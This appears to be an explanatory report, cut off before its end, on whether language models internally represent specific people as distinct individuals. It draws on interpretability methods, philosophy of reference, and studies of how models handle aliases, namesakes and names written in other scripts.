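# Do language models represent specific people as distinct individuals?

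## How a language model turns a name into text about a person

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a large amount of text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it assigns a high probability to the text that actually comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People often ask them about other people, and the answers read like short biographies, with details such as an employer, a date of birth, a prize or a conviction. Many of these details are correct, but some are false, and readers can't tell which from the wording.

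To find out whether a model contains anything that stands for one particular person and nobody else, researchers examine its computation, because fluent text cannot settle the question. This field is called mechanistic interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods and their limits.

In an invented example, Orla Venn is a court reporter on a regional newspaper who covered the trial of Daniel Roake, a company director convicted of fraud. An accountant in another city is also named Orla Venn. Somebody asks a chatbot what Orla Venn had to do with the Roake fraud trial, and it answers that the jury convicted her. Real people have sued over statements much like this one.

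The error could have several causes. The weights may hold a wrong fact about the reporter that links her to a conviction however the user words the question. The model may have confused her with Roake, whose name appears next to hers in a dozen articles, or with the accountant. Or the weights may hold nothing about her, and the model may have produced the kind of sentence that usually follows a name and the words "fraud trial".

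The user sees the same sentence in each case, but the right correction differs. If the weights hold a wrong fact, engineers can try to change that fact. If the model has confused two people, the same change might erase its information about Roake's real conviction without fixing the confusion, so the model needs a way to distinguish them. If the model has no information about Venn, there is no fact to change, and it should decline to answer or work from an article about her.

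### From tokens to a prediction

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build the list, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into one token. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives 50,000 to 200,000 tokens as the typical length of the list.

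A tokenizer keeps frequent words as single tokens and splits rare ones into pieces that have little to do with meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives examples from Llama 2 7B, whose tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, but "hawaii" into four. A common name such as "Obama" is often a single token. A rarer name such as "Orla Venn" might become "Or", "la", "V" and "enn", none of which identifies a person.

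The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Layers do not overwrite the vector at a token's position. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this running sum, the residual stream, central to the study of such models. If h is the vector at one position, a layer computes

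new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

and every later layer can read whatever earlier ones have added.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. In a model that generates text, the head compares the query at the current position only with the keys at that position and earlier ones. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one and adds up the values in those proportions. At "Or" the model cannot yet use the rest of Venn's name, but at "enn" it can combine all four pieces.

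The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the residual stream with a pattern fixed in its weights and produces a single number, its activation, based on how closely they match. In Llama 3 and many other recent models, a neuron multiplies two such comparisons together. The neuron then adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream, so only the amount and sign of what it adds can change (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

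Attention and MLP blocks can together rebuild a word from its pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which is split into "un", "h" and "appiness". Attention carries the first two pieces to the position of the last, and MLP blocks then add a representation of the whole word, as if from an internal dictionary. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes a cleaner test of the same process, which splits a word that normally has one token, such as "table", into "ta" and "ble" and compares the result with what the model computes for the intact word. *Token Erasure* extends the idea of an internal dictionary to names, with the musician Neil Young as an example. We can't assume the model has an entry for Orla Venn, because her name may have appeared in its training data only a handful of times, or never.

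After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, producing a biography one token at a time. The model was trained to predict the next token in its training text, and no step in this loop checks a claim about Venn against a record.

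### What the weights hold and what the text supplies

A language model can draw on two sources of information about a person. One is its weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The other is the text it is given, which consists of the user's question, the conversation so far, and any article or search result that the chatbot's software has added.

Copying from that text needs no prior knowledge of the person. The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it makes C more likely as the next token. Barez and colleagues explain that in a small two-layer model, one head first writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. When B appears again, the induction head uses that information to find C and copy it. If an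 article in the prompt contains "Orla Venn, court reporter" and the model has just written "Orla Venn, court", this mechanism favours "reporter" even if the name is new to the model. Larger models do the same in more complicated ways.

A correct description of Venn with her article in the prompt is therefore no evidence about the weights. An error may not come from the weights either. The article names both Venn and Roake, and the model has to track which of them the jury convicted, a task researchers call binding. The simplest check is to ask again without the article. If the model still reports the false conviction, the cause must be the weights or the wording of the question.

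### Reading, finding units, intervening

Researchers gather evidence about the inside of a model in three main ways, and the results support claims of different strength.

One way to study how a model represents a person is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether the name just read belongs to a journalist. Researchers run the model on many names with known occupations, record the vector at the end of each name, and fit the probe to part of the data. If it does well on the rest, the activations contain information about occupation. But a flexible enough classifier can learn almost anything, so Barez and colleagues recommend a control in which researchers assign the labels at random and train the probe again. If a probe scores 90 percent on real occupations and 85 percent on random ones, the result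 is very little evidence that the activations contain information about occupation.

Another approach is to look for units that correspond to recognisable concepts. MLP neurons are obvious candidates, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the representations have to overlap. This led researchers to look for features, which are directions in the activations that each correspond to a concept and need not line up with any one neuron.

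The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Its training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original activation, D is the dictionary, and z lists how much each direction contributes. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the passages that activate it most.

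Researchers now disagree about whether this detour is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B matched a verb to its subject, and that the task took about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in one Qwen model have a single role or one that clearly dominates. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active per token to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, that number rose about twentyfold, although the share of neurons fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent.

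Labels on units need particular care when the question is about people. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron corresponds to the name rather than to any particular John. A unit that responds to "Orla Venn" could likewise respond whether the text is about the reporter or the accountant.

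The remaining approach is to intervene on the model's activations. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with one from another run and see whether the output changes. Suppose two prompts are identical except that one asks about Venn and the other about Roake. Researchers copy the vector at the end of Roake's name, at some middle layer, into the run on Venn. They might then measure the score for "convicted" minus the score for "reported". If the patch sharply raises this difference, the copied vector carries something that the model uses to choose between the two words. In a variant called causal tracing, researchers damage the name and then test which activations bring back the right answer when restored.

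*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of an intervention on features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers then suppressed a group of features for Texas and activated features for California that they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step. But the example is a selected success, as the researchers say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

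### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A toy model shows how a probe can be accurate but misleading. In it, the vector at the end of a name has only two numbers, both +1 for every reporter in the data and both −1 for every defendant. The model's later layers ignore the first number and multiply the second by −4 to get the score for "convicted". A probe uses only the first number and labels the person a reporter if it is positive, so it is right every time on this data. We can now change the numbers for Venn one at a time.

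| State of the vector | Numbers | Probe's label | Score for "convicted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (+1, +1) | reporter | −4 |
| First number flipped | (−1, +1) | defendant | −4 |
| Second number flipped | (+1, −1) | reporter | +4 |

Flipping the first number makes the probe give the wrong label but doesn't change the model's output. The last row matters more for Venn because the probe still labels her a reporter while the model favours the word "convicted".

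Real models show a similar gap. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models encode what kind of person somebody is, for instance that Lionel Messi is a soccer player and therefore an athlete. In Qwen3 14B, a linear readout similar to a probe recovered the right category 85 percent of the time. When the team pushed the activations from one category towards another, the new category became more probable than the old one in only 25 percent of cases. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 92 and 69 percent. The readouts were almost equally accurate in the two models, but their accuracy is a poor guide to how much each model's output depends on the direction they found.

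In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that some features that matter to a probe influence the model's answers much less than others do. Their probe detected truth and falsehood in a Gemma 2 model instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the probe's direction down into autoencoder features. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for their influence on the model's answer flipped up to 27 percent of the true-or-false answers. Removing equally large sets that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random sets flipped 1 percent.

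A probe can also fail to detect information that the model is using. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for image models that count objects. Activations in the middle layers influenced the model's count, even though probes did poorly at reading the count from them. The paper also found some activations in the final layer from which probes could easily read the count, but which had no influence on it.

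Interventions can also miss information that a model uses, because models often carry the same information in several places. If researchers erased "reporter" from the vector at the end of Venn's name and the answer stayed the same, the model could have used another copy. Barez and colleagues warn against reading such a result as proof that the model does not use the information. They add that finding a mechanism, even with a successful intervention, does not guarantee reliable control over what the model writes.

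## What it would mean to represent an individual

Machine-learning researchers call almost any vector inside a model a representation. In that loose sense, a model represents Orla Venn whenever it processes her name, because it has to compute some vector at "enn", the end of the name. This report uses the term "entity representation" for the pattern of internal activity that a model forms when it processes a mention of a particular person or thing. A mention is any stretch of text that names or refers to someone or something, such as "Obama" or "the former president". Since every mention produces such a pattern, the harder question is what the pattern stands for.

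The representation might stand only for the name. It would then be the same for the reporter and the accountant who share that name, and missing when an article calls the reporter "our court correspondent". The "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B behaves like this. Or the representation might stand for a type of person. A model that represents Martin Ødegaard only as a "Norwegian footballer" can give him a plausible birthplace, language and club, and some of these will be right, but it would give Erling Haaland the same ones.

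A description that fits only one person is harder to tell apart from the person. Only Venn fits "the reporter who covered the Roake trial". But suppose the newspaper printed the wrong byline and a colleague covered the trial. A state that represented the description would then be about the colleague, while a state that represented Venn would still be about Venn but would contain a mistake. Goodman and Genone, in *Mental Files and Singular Thought*, make the same distinction between thinking of Barack Obama, whatever descriptions he satisfies, and thinking of the 44th president, whoever that may be. Philosophers call the first kind of thinking singular thought.

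### Five tests

Nobody can read off directly what a state stands for, so the question has to be split into smaller ones that experiments can answer. For the state that a model forms on reading about Venn, they are:

1. Information: does the state carry information about which person the text means?
2. Sameness: does the model form much the same state under her other names and in other contexts?
3. Distinctness: does the state differ from those for other people, including similar people and her namesakes (other people called Orla Venn)?
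4. Use: do the model's answers about her depend on the state?
5. Sharing: are facts that the model learned through one route, such as her full name, available through others, such as a description of her?

The information and use tests follow Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, who turned conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into experiments on language models. The information test uses a probe, and a standard identity turns the probe's score into an amount of information:

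I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the property, h the activation, H(Z) the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss is never smaller than that remaining uncertainty. If a text is equally likely to mean either Orla Venn, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about which of them it is.

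That is a weak result on its own, as the toy model of reporters and defendants showed. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age with no cognitive system involved. The choice of people also matters, because a probe can score perfectly from names alone if everyone in the data has a different name.

To show use, Harding asks for an intervention that makes every plausible probe less certain about the property and leaves what probes find about other properties roughly unchanged. The output must then get worse in the expected way. If a model gave "is" 99 percent and "are" 1 percent after a singular subject, erasing the information about number should move it towards 50 and 50. If it switched to "was" and "were" in the original proportions, the intervention would have affected something other than number.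 In Venn's case, erasing the information about who she is should leave the model about as likely to describe the reporter's life as the accountant's. Even that result would show only that the model uses the state, which it might be using as a representation of her name or her profession.

Harding adds a third criterion, that a state must be able to misrepresent. Researchers can test this by correcting the state and seeing whether the answer improves. Suppose the model has written that the jury convicted Venn, and researchers move the state at her name away from Roake's state and towards Venn's. If the error disappears, the model had probably confused the two people. If it stays, it becomes more likely that the model had the right person but a wrong fact about her. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects misrepresentation as a criterion and objects that Harding makes representation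 less general by tying it to a single task. The second objection matters a good deal for people, because a state that the model used only to complete "Orla Venn works as a" could meet Harding's criteria for that task, but hardly anybody would call it a representation of Venn.

Testing for sameness and distinctness together supplies some of the missing generality. Neither test is enough alone, because a model could pass the sameness test by forming the same vector for everybody, or the distinctness test by forming a random vector at each mention. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both by checking how mentions cluster. Passing both would show that the model sorts mentions by person, but not that it uses the result.

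Sharing is the most demanding test and the easiest to run badly. A model may answer correctly under two names because its training text included the fact under both, so the fact has to be new and appear in the training text in only one form. A failure is also ambiguous. Models that have learned a fact about a person often can't name the person when given the fact, which is known as the reversal curse. This can happen even if the model has a single representation of each person, just as an office that files its folders by name can keep one folder per person and still be slow to find everyone born in Leeds.

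### Why a description is not enough

Philosophers who study names have long debated how a person differs from a description. On one influential theory, a speaker associates a name with a cluster of properties, and the name refers to whoever has most of them, weighted by importance. If no single person fits best, the name refers to nobody. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), accepted that speakers have such clusters of beliefs but argued that they do not determine whom a name refers to.

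People can use a name to refer to someone without knowing a description that singles that person out. Asked about the physicist Richard Feynman, someone may answer that he's "a physicist or something". That description fits thousands of people, but the speaker is still talking about Feynman. In other cases the description singles out the wrong person. Many people have heard only that the logician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt did the work and Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the cluster theory, these people have been talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel", which seems plainly wrong, because they have been talking about Gödel and saying false things about him.

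Kripke gives real examples of the same kind. Many people know the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only for axioms that, as Kripke had heard, Richard Dedekind discovered first. Kripke also notes that biblical scholars hold that Jonah was a real prophet, although almost nothing in the story about him is true. He proposes instead that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of communication. Somebody names a baby, others learn the name, and a speaker at the end of the chain can refer to that person without remembering where the name came from.

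This matters for false biographies. The description in "The jury convicted Orla Venn" fits Roake, but the sentence is about Venn, which is why it can harm her. For the same reason, researchers can't identify whom a state represents by listing the facts that a model associates with that state and finding the person who best fits them.

P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that any description, however many facts it lists, could fit a second thing somewhere else. *Transcendental response* (2022), a teaching handout on Strawson, gives the example that someone on Jupiter might also have written a Sixth Symphony, married an Alma and died in 1911, as the composer Gustav Mahler did. Strawson's solution is to connect the description to something the speaker can point to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* illustrates this with James I. We pick him out as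 the person who came to the throne in 1603, a year we locate by counting back from the present.

A model that has only text can't point at anything, so its position resembles what Strawson called story-relative identification. A listener who is told that a man and a boy stood by a fountain, and that the man had a drink, knows which of the two drank but not which man in the world he was. Strawson allowed that even here "connection with the framework remains, through the identity of the story teller" (quoted in Bayne (2005), *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*). For a model, the story tellers are the people who wrote its training text and the user's prompt. So the five tests can show that a model distinguishes Venn from everyone else in the text it has processed, but whether its state is about her or an exact double in another town depends on where the text came from.

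### Mental files

If neither a name nor a list of facts is enough, something else has to hold the facts together. Many philosophers use the idea of a mental file. In Recanati's version (*Singular Thought*, 2009), a person who can gain information about an object opens a file and stores what they learn there. Recanati's file on Mont Blanc includes its name, its height of 4,000 metres and its use as an example in letters between two philosophers. The file is about whatever the information came from, even if some of the entries are false. Similarly, a guest who asks about "the man drinking a martini" is asking about the man they see, even if his glass holds water.

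Some mental files, such as one on a man across the room, last only as long as the situation does. Others, which Recanati calls encyclopedic, collect information from any source over years. What a language model computes about a person in the prompt is roughly like the first kind, and what its weights store about a well-known person is roughly like the second. The comparison is limited because Recanati's theory is about minds that perceive things.

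On the single-record view, a model has one internal representation for each known person, with that person's facts attached to it. On the association view, the model has only many separate links from name strings and contexts to likely continuations. For example, one link goes from "Orla Venn" and "works as" to "reporter", and another from "Orla Venn" and "trial" to "convicted", but nothing ties the two together as facts about one woman. On a mixed view, the model has records for some people or some kinds of fact and separate links for the rest.

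### Do a model's words refer?

A model could have no record of Venn and still write sentences about her. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's output is more like a text message or a trail of ants that happens to spell a sentence, and their answer builds on Kripke.

The argument starts from how little a speaker needs to know to refer to someone. Luke, a student, has read one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. When Luke repeats it in a message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead and he couldn't tell the two men apart. So reference does not require true beliefs about a person, or experience of them. On this account, Luke can refer to Peano and the ants can't, because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano.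 *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that this risks making reference too thin, as if it were just a chain from a model's output, through its training data, to a person's use of a word and then to an object.

Sceptics argue that a language model receives only strings of symbols, and that symbols alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people used the name "Peano" to write about Peano, and that this history connects the name to him whether or not the model has any access to that connection. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that many people can share a name. The training text contains "Muhammad" in connection with a great many men, so the model's vector for the name may have no dominant source. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source, then a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking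 about the boxer. This is a serious problem for any account that gives each name string one fixed referent. It is less serious if reference depends on the history of each particular use, because the chatbot may have copied the name from the customer's own message.

The argument also needs the model to belong to the language community. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that it appears to, since chatbots converse in ordinary ways. They consider two reasons for doubt. Membership might require drawing the usual inferences from a word, but models learn links between words best. It might instead require intending to use the name as others do. They leave this second doubt open, and warn against requiring more of models than of children, who use names successfully without any theory of reference.

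If the argument works, "the jury convicted Orla Venn" is a false statement about Venn even when the model's weights hold nothing about her. That conclusion is about words, so neither the argument's success nor its failure is evidence about the single-record view. We need the five tests to find out what the model represents internally.

### Hard cases

The hardest test of whether a model represents people as distinct individuals is two people with the same name. Suppose one Orla Venn is a reporter and another is an accountant. If a model forms different states for the name in an article about a court and an article about tax, it may be distinguishing the occupations rather than the women. A better test would use two reporters with the same name, in passages that identify them by something other than their work. When the name appears without context, nothing determines which woman it refers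 to, so a state that blends the two is not an error.

A pseudonym creates the opposite problem. Suppose the reporter also publishes crime novels as Lena Marsh, and no text in the training data connects the two names. The model should then form two states, and it would fail the sameness test because it lacked evidence. This happens to people too. In *Conversation with François Recanati* (Belleri and Palmira, 2014), Recanati describes "Frege cases", in which someone has two files on one object without realising it. It would be more informative to tell the model that Marsh is Venn and test whether it can then use facts learned under one name when asked about the other.

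When a person is known for only one fact, as Gödel is to many people, it is hard to tell a record from a single link. If the training text mentions Roake only as the director convicted of fraud, both views predict that the model will state that fact, and there is no second fact with which to test sharing. Researchers would have to add one, for example by training the model on a sentence about Roake's daughter that doesn't mention the trial. They could then ask the model about the convicted director's family.

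The last case is two people with identical recorded facts, such as two reserve players who each appear once in the same squad list, with the same age, position and club. Their different names can produce different internal states in the model, so a difference between those states doesn't show that the model distinguishes the men themselves. If they also share a name, no amount of training on that text can teach the model which is which. A user can still refer to them as two people in a prompt, for example by writing that one of them has left the club. Tałasiewicz discusses the corresponding problem for Recanati's theory, which is how a thinker can tell apart two mental files that hold the same information. A model could in principle tell the men apart by where each one appears in the text.

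### What each view predicts

Many results fit both main views. For example, replacing the state for "Venn" with the state for "Roake" should change the answer under either view, because the swap also replaces the name. The useful experiments keep the name fixed and vary the person, or keep the person fixed and vary the wording. A mixed view can fit almost any outcome unless its supporters specify in advance which people and facts have records. The version in the table assumes that records exist mainly for people who appear often in the training text.

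| Observation | Single-record view | Association view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads a person's name, then a description of the same person | Both lead to much the same state | The states overlap only where the wordings call for similar continuations | Much the same state for well-documented people, separate states for others |
| It reads about two namesakes with the same job | Two distinct states, stable across contexts | Differences follow the wording of each passage | Distinct states if both people are well documented |
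| Researchers swap the two namesakes' states and keep the name | Answers on many subjects change together | Only answers tied to the swapped context change | Some facts change together and others stay |
| The model learns a new fact under one name | The fact is available under the person's other names | It is available only in similar wordings | It carries over for well-documented people, with gaps |
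| Engineers change one stored fact | The new answer appears however the user refers to the person | It appears only in wordings close to those used for the change | It appears in many wordings but not all |
| The model makes a false claim | The right record has a wrong entry, or the model has used another person's record | The name and the context together favour a common continuation | Either cause is possible, the second mostly for obscure people |

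## One person under several names, several people under one name

"Barack Obama", "Obama" and "the former president" can all refer to one man, and "Obama" can also refer to his wife. Researchers test whether a model represents such mentions as the same person or different people by comparing its internal states for them, and by asking it questions that it can answer reliably only if it matches names with the right people.

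### Measuring whether mentions group by person

For *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata and colleagues ran about 164,500 sentences through five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The sentences mention 7,877 people, places, organisations and other things. The team recorded the vector at the last token of each mention and averaged the vectors for each entity. They then assigned every mention to the entity with the nearest average, which gives each entity a group of mentions. Two measures describe how well these groups match the truth:

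purity = (1/N) × sum over groups of the mentions that belong to the group's most common entity

inverse purity = (1/N) × sum over entities of the mentions that fall in the entity's own group

N is the total number of mentions. Purity falls when a group mixes different people, and inverse purity falls when one person's mentions are split across groups. The overall score, F1, is 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity).

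Suppose each vector is a single number, and the data contain three mentions of a reporter named Orla Venn and four of an accountant with the same name. One mention of the reporter has the value 11 and comes from a review of a novel she published as Lena Marsh, and one mention of the accountant has the value 15 and comes from the results of a charity run.

| Person | Positions of her mentions | Average | Mentions nearest to that average |
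|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | 0, 1, 11 | 4 | 0, 1, 4, 4, 5 |
| Accountant | 4, 4, 5, 15 | 7 | 11, 15 |

The reporter's group has three mentions of the accountant and two of the reporter, and the accountant's group has one of each. The most common person in each group accounts for 3 + 1 of the seven mentions, so purity is 4/7, or 0.57. Only three mentions are in the right group, so inverse purity is 3/7, or 0.43, and F1 is 0.49. If the model had placed the book review at 2 and the charity run at 6, all three scores would be 1.

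Some names are harder than others. In the data, "Ohio" means the state 198 times and the river 12 times, which leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty. "Oxford" is split between the city, the university, a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency, which leaves 1.72 bits. Using each model's best layer and summarising F1 across the range of difficulty, Sakata and colleagues found scores of 0.8 to 0.9 for names that several entities share, and 0.66 to 0.8 for entities that go by several names. The two ranges can't be compared directly, because the team scored the first by name and the second by entity.

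Much of a model's ability to separate entities that share a name, and to link different names for one entity, comes from context. At layer 0 of Llama 2 7B, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together, and the score for shared names is 0.38. By layer 8 the two Georgias are clearly separate and the score is 0.87. The score for varied names also rises, from 0.3 to 0.81, and then falls in later layers, perhaps because those layers are preparing the next word. Names for the same entity remain difficult to link when their spellings have little in common. For example, the basketball team Saski Baskonia has also been called Taugrés, and its F1 in the same model is only 0.5.

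### How much the grouping proves

The team reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions before computing these scores. They had good reason to, because with thousands of dimensions even random vectors pass the test. Random vectors of length 1 are almost perpendicular to each other in such a large space. If an entity has n mentions, the squared distance from one mention to the entity's own average is about 1 − 1/n, because the average includes that mention. The squared distance to the average of another entity with n mentions is about 1 + 1/n. With five mentions each, the squared distances are about 0.8 and 1.2, so almost every random vector is assigned to the right group.

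Linear discriminant analysis, the method used for the reduction, finds directions that separate different entities and keep mentions of the same entity together, so it requires labels showing which entity each mention refers to. Ordinary word vectors, which ignore context, scored much lower after the same treatment. Still, like a successful probe, the result shows only that some 20 directions carry enough information to sort the mentions, not that the model itself sorts them that way.

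The team also gave the models every sentence twice and used the second copy. When a model first reaches the name in "Alice went to Paris", it has seen nothing about Alice, so testing it there would show very little. By the second copy, it has seen the whole sentence. The scores therefore measure what a model can represent after it has read the sentence once, not when "Orla Venn" first appears in the opening line of an article.

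The choice of entities is the biggest limitation for our purposes. A country and a US state are different kinds of things, and the sentences about them differ in topic, so a model could separate them without representing either as an individual. Sakata and colleagues also point out that their method can't detect whether a model confuses Barack and Michelle Obama if only one of them is in the data.

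The researchers did look for signs that the model uses these states. They inserted the state for a mention into a question asking which of two entities the mention referred to. Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was higher for entities with better-separated states, but the correlation was only 0.18. In another test, Llama 2 7B completed sentences about when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters. When an organisation's names were similar, 71 percent of the completions matched the most common completion, compared with 39 percent when the names were very different. The team attributes the drop to confused representations, but it could also arise because the unusual names are rare in the training text.

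### The same fact under another name

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested alternative names on a larger scale. Wikipedia redirects birth names, pseudonyms, abbreviations and common misspellings to the right article. The team used these redirects to ask 13 models for the same fact under different names, with nearly 15,900 pairs of questions about people and other things.

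The answers often changed from right to wrong, or the reverse. Small spelling differences had the least effect, while aliases and abbreviations had much more. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the less usual name produced the better answer. The same model gave José García Castro's sport as baseball, but correctly gave soccer when the question used another of his names, Pepillo II. In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs, Pythia-12B was right under exactly one of the two names for 23.7 percent of them.

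The association view predicts these failures, but Nishida and colleagues also found evidence against a pure version of it. If a model learned facts separately for each name, its accuracy under a name should depend on how often that name appears in the training text, and mentions of the person under other names should make no difference. The team counted both in the training text of ten open models. For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.14 with an entity's total mentions, controlling for the frequency of the name in the question, and 0.07 with that name's frequency, controlling for total mentions. Accuracy also correlated with total mentions in most of the other models, although in some of the larger ones it correlated as strongly or more strongly with the name's own frequency.

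So text that uses one name seems to help a model answer questions that use another. The correlations are small, though, and facts about frequently mentioned people may be easier to guess. Pythia-12B was also barely better than chance at judging whether two names belonged to the same entity, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) of 0.522.

### The same two names in another script

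Changing the script in which two names are written doesn't change whether they belong to the same person. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, a public database. Each pair joins a person's usual name to an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. The researchers used existing spellings of both names in the Latin alphabet and in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. They asked models whether the two names belonged to one person. For comparison, they also paired each person's name with the name of someone else, nearly always someone with the same occupation.

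Qwen2.5-7B recognised far fewer of the true pairs in Devanagari:

| Language of the question | True pairs accepted, both names in Devanagari | True pairs accepted, both names in Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 8.5% | 35.1% |
| Hindi | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| English | 28.2% | 56.3% |

The model rejected at least 98.6 percent of the false pairs in all of these conditions. The wording of the question also affected how many true pairs it accepted. With Marathi questions and Latin names, it accepted 44 and 52 percent of true pairs under two wordings that asked whether the names referred to the same person, but only 10 percent when asked whether one was "another name" of the other.

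Other models made the opposite error and accepted too many pairs. When the question was in Marathi and the names in Devanagari, Gemma 2 2B accepted 91.8 percent of true pairs but correctly rejected only 25.2 percent of false ones. Because it accepted most pairs, true or false, its high score on true pairs is not evidence that it could identify the people. The drop in Qwen2.5-7B also appeared in Malayalam, which has a different script from Marathi and belongs to a different language family. The model accepted 5.3 percent of 374 true pairs in Malayalam script and 48.8 percent in Latin script.

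Qwen's tokenizer splits a Devanagari name into 16.5 tokens on average and the usual Latin spelling into 5.7. To test whether this explained the difference in answers, Gopal and colleagues automatically converted the Devanagari names into Latin letters. This cut the names to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens but did not reliably improve the answers, while using the usual Latin spellings did. The automatic version of Narendra Modi, for example, was "naremdra modi", which is nearly right but probably rare in the training text. Familiar spelling seems to matter along with the number of tokens.

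### When the spelling gives the answer away

Qwen2.5-7B can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant information. Gopal and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal states for pairs in Latin script, then tested it on 120 people whose names appeared in Devanagari. On Marathi questions, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.925, compared with 0.525 for the model's own answers. The probe correctly identified 78.9 percent of the true pairs that the model had rejected. These results suggest but do not establish that the model recognised these people internally and rejected the pairs anyway.

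But a much simpler classifier did just as well without using the model's internals, with a balanced accuracy of 0.933. It used five measurements of the two strings, such as how many characters they shared and whether they ended in the same token. Most of the true pairs were longer and shorter versions of one name, so their spelling was similar. The false pairs matched in occupation and often in country, but not in spelling. One of them was Lady Gaga and Reese Witherspoon, a pair that can be rejected without knowing who either woman is.

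The team therefore rebuilt the false pairs so that their names looked more alike, and retrained both classifiers. The string classifier fell to 0.796, while the probe stayed at 0.908. With English questions, the probe scored 0.879 and the string classifier again scored 0.796. The model's states therefore contain information that those five measurements don't capture. This could be knowledge of who the people are, subtler spelling patterns, or the familiarity of the names.

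The rebuilt test is still far from perfect. A person's name usually resembles their own full name more than it resembles anyone else's, so only 25 of the 120 test people had a closely matched false pair. The most informative cases are true pairs with little spelling in common, such as George Eliot and Mary Anne Evans, because matching them requires having learned that they are the same person. The test set had only 18 such pairs. The probe got 39 percent of them right and the string classifier 22 percent, which is weak evidence that the model recognises a person behind two unrelated names.

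### How a model can rank pairs well and still answer wrongly

To answer a yes-or-no question, the model computes a score for each answer, and the higher score wins. Gopal and colleagues worked with the difference:

margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

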